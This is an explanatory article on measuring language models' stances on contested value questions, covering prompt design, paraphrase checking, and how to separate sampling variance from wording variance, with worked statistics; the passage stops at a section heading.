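# Designing survey questions that get consistent answers from language models on contested values

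## Survey questions put to language models

A language model is a computer program that, given a piece of text, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these programs. In recent years researchers have asked language models the questions that pollsters ask people, about abortion, gun law or the death penalty, and have treated the replies as the model's position. Many of these are contested value questions, on which informed people disagree because their values differ, so no reply can be marked correct. Researchers want to identify the model's stance, meaning the side it takes and how strongly it takes it.

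### Origins and uses

The practice took its present shape in 2023 with OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced it in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They put the questions to nine models and compared each model's answers with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. They used existing polls because experts had already chosen the topics and refined the wording, thousands of people had already answered, and multiple-choice questions are easy to turn into prompts. They took the models' answers to reflect the opinions of the people involved in designing the models, not opinions of the models' own.

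Similar work appeared around the same time as OpinionQA. Some researchers were already using the Political Compass Test, a web questionnaire that places people on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed that work and traced the first paper to January 2023, a month after a similar blog post. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted models to the output of particular news media and checked them against US surveys on COVID-19 and consumer confidence. A few months later, a team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, turned to international surveys. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected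 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They warned that the results could contain biases from the measurement itself because nobody designed these surveys for language models, and that warning still applies.

Much of the later work looks for political bias. For example, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 14 languages and found that most of them lean libertarian-left on average. Other studies compare models with one another or with national populations, and some check models' values before or during deployment. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that when models screen content, give advice or grade other models' work, evaluators take a single yes or no as the model's judgment. Developers also audit their own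 models, though not necessarily with poll questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describe evaluations that the companies built to measure political bias.

### From question to stance

Take the question "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" A researcher who wants a model's stance on it might send this text:

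> Is euthanasia morally acceptable?
> A. Yes
> B. No
> Answer with the letter only.

An item consists of a question, its answer options and the instruction. A form is one version of the item, with its own wording, order and options. Printing "No" first makes another form, and so does asking "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" The second change is a paraphrase, a rewording meant to keep the question's meaning. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) use almost the same question and paraphrase to explain that they expect a consistent model to answer "yes" to both or "no" to both.

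Many surveys replace yes and no with an agreement (Likert) scale. The respondent reads a statement, such as "Euthanasia is morally acceptable", and marks a point between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". Scales differ in whether they allow a neutral answer. The Political Compass Test has four points and no middle, so a respondent must lean one way. A World Values Survey item on whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants includes "neither agree nor disagree" and "don't know". A questionnaire may also mix statements that favour one political side with statements that favour the other, so that agreement means opposite things on different items. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) therefore recodes some items so that the whole scale runs in one political direction.

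One of the two common ways to collect a model's answer is to read the probabilities it assigns to the option letters, without having it write a reply. Santurkar and colleagues did this. Their example question asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, and the model's log-probabilities are −0.6 for "A great deal", −0.8 for "A fair amount", and below −13 for the other two answers. Exponentiating these figures and dividing each result by the total gives probabilities of about 55% for the first answer, 45% for the second, and almost zero for the others.

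Alternatively, the researcher lets the model write a reply and records it. The reply depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the selection of each next word. At temperature zero, the program always selects the most probable next word, so in principle the same form always produces the same reply. At higher settings, it sometimes selects less probable words. Röttger and colleagues and Moore and colleagues used temperature zero, whereas Huang used a temperature of one and made 1.35 million separate requests. Consistent replies at temperature zero do not show that a model strongly favors one answer. In the gun example, a model with a 55-45 split would write "A great deal" every time, and the transcripts would not show that the second answer was almost as probable.

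Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tabulates 25 survey-based studies of models. Five of them read probabilities, seven appear to have drawn one reply per question, and four appear to have drawn a hundred. His experiments with the World Values Survey show that the choice of method affects how closely a model seems to match human respondents.

Models sometimes argue both sides or write that an AI has no personal opinions instead of choosing an option. Researchers usually respond with forced choice, a format that requires one of the listed options, typically through a line such as "You have to pick one of the four options". Ten of the twelve Political Compass studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used prompts of this kind. When the team removed the line, five of the ten models they tested gave valid answers to at most one of the 62 statements,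 and even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter. These were 2023 models, and rates will differ today, but a side that a model picks only under instruction is still a weaker basis for a claim about the model than one it picks unprompted.

In that experiment, only 6% of a sample of 100 invalid replies were refusals in the strict sense, meaning that they declined to answer, while 63% set out arguments for both sides. Some replies mix an answer with a refusal. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model that Durmus and colleagues studied chose "Depends on the situation" and then added that, as an AI system, it does not make moral judgments. Coders might disagree about whether to record this as a moderate stance or as no stance.

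Refusals tend to be concentrated on contested questions, so researchers who drop unanswered questions will tend to lose the contested ones. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a Llama model refused to answer the two most value-laden items on the questionnaire, and a model named AceGPT refused to answer about national pride. The main analysis in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares European values, keeps only questions that every model answered. This removes eight questions, most of which concern controversial topics or specific institutions.

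The last step is coding, in which the researcher converts the reply into a stance. Even with a closed item, someone has to decide what each option stands for. For example, "yes" to a question in favour of factory farming counts as opposition to animal rights. Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 assign such labels to their questions and then checked them by hand. Among 139 English questions on controversial topics, they found nine with reversed labels. Any one of these errors, if uncorrected, would have made a consistent model look inconsistent. Free-text replies need more interpretation. Huang has a second model read each reply and record the decision, allowing "no clear commitment" as a result and putting refusals in a separate category.

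### Why consistency matters

Suppose a model answers "A. Yes" to the euthanasia item, and the researcher writes that it considers euthanasia acceptable. This claim implies that the model would also have said yes to "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" and would still have said yes if "No" had been listed first. If either change produces a "No", the researcher has learned only how the model responds to one string of text. A single answer supports a claim about a model only if an equivalent question would have received the same answer. Huang concludes that an apparent difference in values means nothing if an equivalent format would reverse it.

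Rewording a question can reverse a model's answer. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when Röttger and colleagues requested its "thoughts" on the statement, but disagreed when they requested its "view", although the two requests are effectively the same question. GPT-3.5 is too old a model to generalise from. Moore and colleagues found larger models relatively consistent across paraphrases, about as consistent as their human participants. But when Huang tested ten frontier models from three companies in 23 configurations in July 2026, the answer format measurably shifted responses in at least one way in every configuration. Researchers therefore need to check whether answers are stable for the particular item and model they are using.

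These checks establish reliability, the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. A reliable result can still lack validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to capture. For example, Debevc and colleagues point out that a model that always picks the first-printed option will land at the centre of the Political Compass once the researcher balances the option order, whether or not anything about the model is centrist.

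Survey researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. George Gallup routinely gave different wordings of a question to different halves of his sample. Gallup's *The Scientific Approach to Question Wording Differences* argues that people have tendencies to respond, rather than fixed attitudes that the right question retrieves. Their responses vary within a range depending on the wording, the preceding questions and the setting. The article's main example is the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law. One poll asked whether the Act was good for America and found general support. Another asked about losing civil liberties to recent anti-terrorism measures and found considerable concern. Gallup interprets the contrast as evidence that Americans liked the idea of such a law but drew back when it threatened their liberties, though critics took it as a sign that polls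 can prove anything.

A change in answers can also reveal a fault in a question. In pilot work for *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important when the question used that term, but supported it more strongly when the question described a situation. The researchers concluded that the term was unfamiliar. Asking only the direct question would have understated support for political freedom.

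How much of this applies to language models depends on what changed between the two forms of the question. If the new wording raises a new consideration, as civil liberties did in the Patriot Act polls, a different answer may be sensible and worth reporting. A different answer is not justified when the forms differ only in using "thoughts" or "view", or in the letter printed beside an option. Telling these two kinds of change apart requires knowing what the question asked, which is often less clear than it looks when the question is contested.

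### What the euthanasia question leaves open

The question "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open things the answer depends on. It is still short and grammatical, and most readers will feel that they understand it.

The question does not specify who, if anyone, asked for the patient to die. The patient may have asked repeatedly and with a clear mind, the family may be asking on behalf of someone who can no longer speak, or nobody may have asked. Many people who accept the first case would be appalled by the last. The question also does not specify the patient's condition, which could be cancer that will be fatal within weeks, chronic pain that is not fatal, early dementia or severe depression.

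People also disagree about whether the word "euthanasia" covers a doctor injecting a lethal drug, prescribing one for the patient to swallow, or switching off a ventilator. This disagreement is separate from whether they approve of these acts.

Finally, even when a question says "morally," a respondent may answer whether the law should permit an act rather than whether the act is right. Moore and colleagues note that a person might oppose euthanasia morally without opposing it legally. They treat "Do you believe that euthanasia should be legalized?" as a related question under the same topic rather than as a paraphrase, and they expect less agreement between the two than between paraphrases.

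Their full list for euthanasia has five questions. Besides moral acceptability and legalisation, it covers whether individuals should have the right to decide when and how they die, whether legalisation could lead to involuntary euthanasia, and whether people could misuse a legal right to it. The coding scheme counts every answer as support for euthanasia or opposition to it. But someone can favour legal euthanasia and also believe that people could misuse it, as most supporters who call for safeguards presumably do. On this list Llama 3 scored about 0.4 for inconsistency, out of a maximum of 0.46, compared with roughly zero on women's rights. The list surely caused some of that inconsistency, though the model may have caused some too. The human participants, who answered the same five questions, were also inconsistent on euthanasia.

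## Measuring how much an answer varies

A researcher has to measure the effects of the questions separately from the effects of the model. In the simplest case, answers vary only because of chance and the wording of the question.

### Sampling variance and wording variance

Suppose a researcher asks a model 20 times whether euthanasia should be legal, using the same form each time at a temperature above zero, and the model says yes 16 times. This variation among answers to the same form is sampling variance. A paraphrase then gets 12 yes replies out of 20. Chance alone could explain the difference. But if the model would still say yes less often to the paraphrase over thousands of repetitions, there is also wording variance, which is variation in the average answer across forms meant to ask the same thing.

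By the law of total variance, these two quantities add up to the total variance of the answers. For a yes-or-no item, yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A wording with a support rate of p then has a sampling variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when the model is evenly split and zero when it always gives the same answer. The wording variance is the variance of the support rates across wordings. The figures below are illustrative.

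| Wording | Support rate | Sampling variance | Squared distance from mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0400 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.1600 | 0.0100 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.0100 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.1275 | 0.0225 |
| E | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.1225 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.169 | 0.041 |

The total variance is 0.21, of which 0.169 is sampling variance and 0.041 is wording variance. Wording E alone accounts for about 60% of the wording variance, which would fall to 0.013 without it. A researcher should therefore check the rate for each wording as well as the summary variance, because a wording with a rate this far from the others may amount to a different question.

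Debevc and colleagues split the variance of Political Compass coordinates in the same way. They calculated how much a coordinate varies under one fixed prompt and how much its expected value varies across 300 prompt configurations, then divided the variation across configurations among factors such as language and instruction phrasing. *Brittlebench* (2026), which covers test questions with correct answers, splits the variance into components for the question, the change made to it, and the individual run. Its derivation shows that the split is equivalent to a random-effects analysis of variance, so researchers can estimate the components with ordinary statistical software.

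### The precision of an average

In the example, sampling accounts for four-fifths of the variance of a single reply. It matters much less for an average over many replies. If a researcher uses K wordings and collects n replies to each, the standard error of the average is:

> √( wording variance / K + sampling variance / (K × n) )

Collecting more replies per wording reduces only the second term, while adding more wordings reduces both. The formula assumes that the K wordings are a random sample of those the researcher could reasonably have used. With the variances from the table, the precision of an estimate from 100 calls to the model depends heavily on how the researcher divides them between wordings and replies per wording.

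| Wordings | Replies per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

With a single wording, the standard error cannot fall below 0.20, no matter how many calls researchers make. The last design is the most precise, but with one reply per wording, researchers cannot separate the two kinds of variance. Few researchers could write 100 paraphrases without changing the question.

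A common mistake is to treat all the replies as independent. With five wordings and 20 replies each, this gives a standard error of 0.046, less than half the correct figure. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports similar gaps in systems that use a language model to score or label text. In its safety and ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

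More data can make a confidence interval more misleading if it is based on one judge and one prompt wording. Messing took 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two model replies, and had three judges score each one under five prompt wordings. He then checked how often a 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all 15 combinations. With 2,000 contests per sample, it did so only 78% of the time. A larger sample narrows the interval around the result for that one combination, which can differ from the average.

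Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, tested whether extra calls help more when they repeat the same wording or when they use new ones. They had ten models simulate shoppers and asked whether each shopper would buy the product a customer had mentioned, either sneakers or boots. They wrote the customer's remark in 50 ways for sneakers and 25 for boots. For three of the models, the table gives the share of simulated 50-shopper studies that detected a preference between the products.

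| Model | 5 wordings, 5 replies each | 5 wordings, 20 replies each | 20 wordings, 5 replies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 14B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

Using four times as many wordings made a large difference, while using four times as many replies made almost none. With the three smallest Qwen models, every design detected almost nothing because the models said yes nearly every time. Some of the gain from adding wordings probably comes from the statistical test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences found for each wording. Five wordings allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest exact two-sided p-value is about 0.06. Even so, the result agrees with the formula.

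Adding simulated respondents does not solve the problem either. Helm and Priebe split the sneaker wordings into two halves and compared them as if they described different products. With 50 shoppers, the sign test, a standard test for paired data, should have found a false difference in 5% of comparisons, but it did so in 31–72% for the nine models whose answers varied at all. The test assumes that each shopper is an independent source of evidence, but a particular wording tends to push many shoppers in the same direction, so adding shoppers does not make up for having few wordings. Helm and Priebe's own test, which treats each wording as one observation, had false positive rates of 2–8% for the same models.

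### Estimating wording variance from few replies

The table of five wordings gives exact support rates. A researcher has to estimate these rates, and estimates from only a few replies will differ even if the wordings are equivalent. On average, chance increases the variance of the observed rates by the sampling variance divided by n, the number of replies per wording.

Chance can add a lot to the observed variance. In the example, the wording variance is 0.051 when the researcher divides by four instead of five, as is usual when the wordings are a sample. With five replies per wording, chance adds about 0.034, so the observed variance would average 0.085, which is two-thirds too high. With 20 replies per wording, chance adds only about 0.008. To correct for this, the researcher calculates p(1 − p)/(n − 1) from each observed rate, averages the results, and subtracts that average from the observed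 variance. If the result is negative, researchers usually report zero.

The uncorrected variance already includes both wording and sampling variance, so dividing it by K and taking the square root gives the standard error directly. Entering it in the formula above as the wording variance would count the sampling variance twice.

A researcher who can read the probabilities of the answer options, as Debevc and colleagues did, does not need this correction. The probabilities give each support rate directly, which removes the sampling term from the standard error but not the wording term.

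### How temperature changes the split

The division between sampling and wording variance depends on temperature. At temperature zero, the model in the example would always answer yes to wordings A to D and no to wording E. The sampling variance would fall from 0.169 to zero, but the wording variance would rise from 0.041 to 0.16, because a yes rate of 0.60 would become 1 and a yes rate of 0.35 would become 0.

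Debevc and colleagues calculated results for temperatures from zero to two. In their four largest models, total variation stayed roughly flat. As temperature rose, more of it came from the spread of answers under one prompt and less from differences between prompts. This shift was much stronger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models. They conclude that temperature zero can make a model look more stable than it is, and they use a temperature of one for their main results.

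In practice, a model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary at that setting, with standard deviations of up to nine percentage points.

### Distances between answer distributions

A support rate is enough for a yes-or-no item. When an item has several options, researchers often compare the full distribution of answers under one wording with the distribution under another. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance. To calculate it for distributions P and Q, a researcher averages them, option by option, to get a distribution M. The researcher then calculates the divergence of P from M, which is the sum over options of P × log₂(P/M), and does the same for Q. The distance is the square root of the average of the two divergences. It is 0 when the distributions are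 identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

In the example, wordings A and B are 0.12 apart, and wordings A and E are 0.50 apart. The measure does not show which wording produced more support, or whether the majority changed sides. A fall in support from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses the majority but gives a distance of 0.09, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.85 keeps a large majority but gives 0.24. Chance differences between small samples also tend to inflate the distance, since it cannot be negative.

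The Jensen-Shannon distance also doesn't depend on the order of the options, which is a serious drawback for agreement scales. Suppose a model always answers "strongly agree" to one form of a question, "agree" to a second and "strongly disagree" to a third. The second and third forms are both at a Jensen-Shannon distance of 1 from the first. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) uses the 1-Wasserstein distance for this reason. It measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. On a five-point scale, the second form is at a distance of 1 from the first, and the third is at a distance of 4. However, this measure assumes that the steps between adjacent options are equal.

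### The generalizability coefficient

Researchers who want to compare models need to know whether the differences between models are large relative to the measurement error. The generalizability coefficient expresses this as a proportion:

> variance between models / (variance between models + error variance of a model's average)

A value near 1 means that most of the observed difference would reappear with new wordings and new replies. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, gives a more detailed version. Its purpose is to tell prompts apart, so the variance between prompts is the numerator, and the formula divides each source of error by the number of repetitions, the number of models, or both. A researcher can enter different numbers to work out in advance whether an audit needs more repetitions or more models. In a survey of models' values,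 the researcher instead wants to tell models apart, so the variance between models becomes the numerator and the wordings are a source of error.

Which sources of variation count as error depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes relative from absolute reliability, and only absolute reliability counts every source of variation as error. Suppose a new wording lowers every model's support for euthanasia by ten percentage points. The models' ranking stays the same, so relative reliability is unaffected, but absolute reliability falls. A researcher can rely on relative reliability to claim that one model is more supportive than another, but needs absolute reliability to claim that a particular model supports euthanasia.

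Both versions of the coefficient depend on which models the researcher includes. In the design with five wordings and 20 replies each, the error variance is about 0.01. If that variance is the same for every model and the models' true support rates have a standard deviation of 0.20, the absolute coefficient is 0.80. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the coefficient falls to 0.20, even though each model's answers are just as stable. A low coefficient may therefore mean only that the models have similar support rates.

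### Comparing noise with differences between models

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad gave 12 models ten items from the Integrated Values Survey, which merges the World Values Survey with the European Values Study. The items cover topics such as abortion, homosexuality, national pride and the importance of God.

Nguyen and Ahmad kept the text of each item fixed and varied the instruction before it. They always told the model to answer as a human being, but worded this role in ten ways, such as "an average person" or "a world citizen". They wrote each of the ten in three tones, which made 30 instructions. The neutral versions introduced the question plainly, the friendly ones used phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the ones they call combative asked for a direct and decisive answer. They measured sampling variation separately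 by running one instruction ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a reply.

For each model and item they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

> (standard deviation across seeds + standard deviation across instructions) / standard deviation between models

A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models. Three of the 120 model-item pairs had no ratio because of refusals. Of the remaining 117, 49 had ratios above 1, including 14 above 2. The median ratio was 0.87, and the highest was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion. Abortion was also the least reliable item overall, with a median of 1.38.

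Size and developer were poor predictors of reliability. Given the same prompts, GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten items and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. The three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 never exceeded 1.

Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which locates countries on two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. Under the neutral tone, every model that gave enough answers to be mapped fell in the self-expression half, so the evidence for the models' general region is stronger than the evidence for any model's exact position.

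The count of 49 pairs with a ratio above 1 depends partly on how the two standard deviations are combined. Variances of independent sources add up, but standard deviations do not, so the usual method is to square the standard deviations, add the squares and take the square root. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this and describe their sum as a conservative upper bound on the noise. Their method raises the ratio, which makes it harder for a model to pass as reliable. For Phi3-Mini on homosexuality, the two standard deviations are 1.40 and 1.51 and the spread between models is 2.16. Adding the standard deviations gives a ratio of 1.35, whereas the square-root method gives 0.95. The square-root method leaves about 37 of the 49 pairs above 1, based on the rounded published figures.

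Measuring the two kinds of variation at different temperatures adds to the overestimate. For the open-weight models, Nguyen and Ahmad measured variation across instructions at temperature zero and variation across seeds at temperature one. In the euthanasia example, this would give a wording variance of 0.16 and a sampling variance of 0.169. Their sum, 0.329, is well above the true total of 0.21 at temperature one.

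For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error is in the opposite direction. Anthropic's interface has no seed parameter, and Nguyen and Ahmad queried the model at deterministic settings, so they recorded a sampling variance of zero on all ten items. They treat the model's ratios as lower bounds. A seed makes a random reply reproducible, but they could have measured sampling variance without one by repeating the same request at a temperature above zero.

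Another problem is that the denominator depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding one model with unusual answers would lower every model's ratio without making any of them more consistent. On homosexuality, the median ratio was only 0.57, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored 0.57. Yet 25 of its 29 other answers to that item differed from its answer to the first instruction. Nguyen and Ahmad call these sign flips, but they counted any different number on the ten-point scale, so a change from 8 to 9 would count. The standard deviation of 1.23 suggests that many of the changes were small.

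The 30 instructions may also not be equivalent. "An average person" and "a world citizen" might reasonably give different answers about national pride. And since every instruction asks the model to answer as a human, the results describe how models simulate people, which may differ from how they answer without an assigned role. Differences in tone are less open to this objection because a friendly invitation and a direct request ask for the same information, so the 2.41-unit shift is still strong evidence that Mistral-7B's position is unreliable.

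### Separating the prompt from the construct

A crossed design compares these influences more directly. It combines every version of one part of the prompt with every version of the others, including the part that is supposed to change the answer. Schwager and colleagues did this with personality questionnaires. They described five different people to the models, and wrote five versions each of the description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the options, such as 1–5 or A–E. This gives 3,125 prompts for each item. Answers should differ between the five people, since personality is the construct the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Schwager and colleagues call differences caused by the wording or the option symbols "prompt artifacts".

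Researchers tested 13 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. On the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire with a five-point scale, two versions of a prompt about the same person gave answer distributions that were on average 0.50 to 1.05 scale points apart, depending on the model. Changing the task instruction or the option symbols generally had a larger effect than rewording the item or the description of the person. Even in the 14-billion-parameter models, these prompt changes explained more of the variation in answers on some items than which person the prompt described.

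They express the last result as the artifact share, which is the variation explained by the four irrelevant parts divided by the variation explained by all five parts, including the person. If all five mattered equally, the share would be 80%. A share just above 50% means that the person explained more variation than the typical artifact, though less than the four artifacts together. The share also depends on the choice of people, just as Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio depends on the choice of models. Five people with very similar personalities would produce a high artifact share in any model.

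The versions of the task instruction are also less alike than Schwager and colleagues suggest when they call them equivalent almost by definition. One version tells the model to respond in a way that matches its description, while the others mention a psychological evaluation or simply ask how well the statement fits. The first could easily make a model follow the persona more closely, so some of the measured artifact may be a sensible response to a different request. This objection doesn't apply to the option symbols, since replacing numbers with letters has no bearing on personality.

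In such a design, a small effect can mean that the model failed to process part of the prompt. Schwager and colleagues give this explanation for Llama-3.2-1B, which barely reacted to some parts of the prompt. The model also reacted little to the person. A researcher who had varied only the wording might have mistaken the weak reaction for robustness.

Testing every combination of factors soon takes too many runs. The design of Debevc and colleagues has 134,400 possible combinations when it includes political personas, so they sampled 300 for each condition, spread evenly over the versions of each factor. This is enough to estimate the average effect of each factor but not every interaction between factors. Language alone often shifted a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. With 5,400 configurations per model, almost any real effect is statistically significant, so Debevc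 and colleagues judge each factor by the size of its effect.

Wording is sometimes a minor source of error. When Messing analysed AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models' replies are safe, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. A further 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. A full design with eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

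On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance to prompt wording. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. MMLU questions have correct answers, so the low figure may not carry over to contested value questions. The figure also excludes a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter and produced many replies that were cut off before they reached an answer. If Messing had included it and marked those replies wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance. He had good reason to exclude it because it changed the answer format, but an estimate of wording variance depends on which wordings the researcher treats as equivalent.

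## Rewording a question without changing its meaning

Differences in a model's answers across wordings count as measurement error only if the wordings mean the same thing. If one wording has a different meaning, a model that interprets it correctly should answer it differently, and the researcher will record that difference as inconsistency.

### Building and checking a paraphrase set

Researchers usually start with one question, have a language model write several rewordings, and compare each with the original. If a sensible person could say yes to one version and no to another without contradiction, the two are not paraphrases, even if they look similar.

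Moore and colleagues removed a paraphrase that changed the question's meaning. One version began "Is it the government's responsibility to offer a route to citizenship" and the other "Should the government provide a path to citizenship", and both referred to undocumented immigrants already in the country. Replacing "path" with "route" is harmless, but "responsibility" introduces a duty. Someone who thinks a path to citizenship is good policy, but not something the government owes anyone, would say yes to the "should" version and no to the "responsibility" version. Those answers would lower a consistency score as much as the opposite pair, which would be much harder to defend because a government with a responsibility to do something presumably should do it.

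GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases for that study, and the researchers read every English one. They removed three out of 657 on controversial topics and none out of 396 on uncontroversial ones. For the Chinese, German and Japanese sets, they showed 546 annotators the versions of a question and asked whether they all meant the same thing. The annotators rated the versions as equivalent significantly more often than chance, which is a low standard because every version should be equivalent.

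Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, built a similar set. They had a small OpenAI model write 200 opinion questions on technology, public policy, work culture and education, with five paraphrases of each. One author read all 1,000 paraphrases and corrected or regenerated about 7%, compared with the 0.5% that Moore and colleagues removed from their controversial set. Differences between the models that wrote the paraphrases may explain some of this gap, but the reviewers probably also applied different standards.

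Some paraphrases that passed the review are still questionable. In the published example, four of the five paraphrases arguably change the original question, "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?"

| Paraphrase | Possible change of meaning |
|---|---|
| "Should governments eliminate tuition fees for university-level education?" | Students would still have other costs, such as books and housing. |
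| "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?" | A policy can be fair without being the best use of public money, and grants could remove the burden while fees remain. |
| "Do you support the idea of publicly funded college education for all citizens?" | Public funding may cover only part of the cost, and "citizens" leaves out foreign students. |
| "Should students have the right to attend university without paying tuition fees?" | A right is a stronger claim than a good policy. |

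A respondent who favours fees for wealthy students and grants for poor ones could say yes to the question about fairness and no to the one about eliminating fees. If "responsibility" changes the meaning of the citizenship question, "right" surely changes the meaning of this one.

Paraphrases that change a question's meaning can have a large effect on the results. Alhetelah and Ahmad's main measure is the consistency rate, the share of a question's paraphrases that receive the most common answer. Suppose a model always answers according to the meaning of the question. If one paraphrase in a set of five changes the meaning enough to reverse the model's answer, the set scores 80%. If 45% of the sets contain such a paraphrase, the model scores 91% overall, the same as the best model in the study. Changes of meaning that reverse an answer are probably less common than that, but a reader cannot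 rule them out from the score alone.

A slight change in a question's meaning is more likely to change the answer when the question is contested. It will rarely turn a yes into a no when the question is whether Thanksgiving is worth celebrating, but it may well do so when the question is about euthanasia, because the considerations are more evenly balanced. Contested questions will therefore show more apparent inconsistency, even if changes of meaning are equally common in both kinds of question.

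A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and accept only trivial rewordings, such as "In your view" for "Do you think". These miss much of the variation in answers that other reasonable wordings would reveal. Researchers should check that paraphrases keep the original meaning before anyone sees the models' answers, because removing paraphrases that received different answers will make any model look consistent.

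### Paraphrases and related questions

Moore and colleagues' study is still the main reference point because it compares paraphrases with other kinds of variation and includes human participants. Their dataset, ValueConsistency, has 8,005 questions on 335 topics, counting every paraphrase and translation, or 3,793 questions on 180 topics without the translations. GPT-4 generated both controversial and uncontroversial topics relevant to the United States, China, Germany or Japan.

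The study measures how consistent answers are across paraphrases of a question, across different questions on the same topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and across the four countries' languages. Its score, a variant of the Jensen-Shannon measure described earlier, ranges from zero for identical answers to about 0.46 for a complete reversal between support and opposition. The models include GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

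Of the 165 human participants, 84 answered several questions about one topic and 81 answered every paraphrase of one question per topic. They saw only English questions about controversial US topics. The models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as these participants or more consistent. Across questions on the same topic, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3.

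This comparison has two weaknesses that bias it in opposite directions. The researchers could read a model's probabilities, but had to count a person's answer as either 0% or 100% support. A model that moves from 55% to 45% support therefore scores almost zero for inconsistency, while a person who changes their answer after an equally small shift counts as having reversed completely. But a person who sees several paraphrases of one question may recognise them and repeat their earlier answer, which a model cannot do when it receives each question separately.

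Related questions ask for different judgments, as in the five euthanasia questions, so agreement across them should be lower than agreement across paraphrases. A supporter of legal euthanasia who worries about misuse and involuntary deaths would give three answers that count as support and two that count as opposition, for an inconsistency of about 0.45, almost the maximum. A score of zero would not be ideal either, because it could mean that the model reacts to the word "euthanasia" and ignores the rest of the question. Paraphrases all ask for the same judgment, so a model that is as inconsistent across them as across related questions has a more serious problem.

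Controversy reduced consistency more in some models than in others. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Models were generally somewhat less consistent when they wrote open-ended answers, though Llama 2 was an exception.

Moore and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with base models. A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers fine-tune it by training it further to follow instructions and behave like an assistant. The base models were more consistent, except that the fine-tuned Llama 3 was more consistent than its base version across paraphrases. Across related questions, the base Llama 3 averaged 0.12, and its scores on individual topics ranged from 0.07 to 0.20, compared with 0 to 0.45 for the fine-tuned version.

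Base models may score as more consistent than fine-tuned models without holding steadier positions. A model that gives support and opposition nearly equal probability on every question will score close to zero for inconsistency because its answers barely change. Fine-tuning may give a model definite answers, which can conflict with one another. Moore and colleagues leave the cause of the difference open, partly because they had no access to the developers' fine-tuning data.

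### Raw agreement and chance agreement

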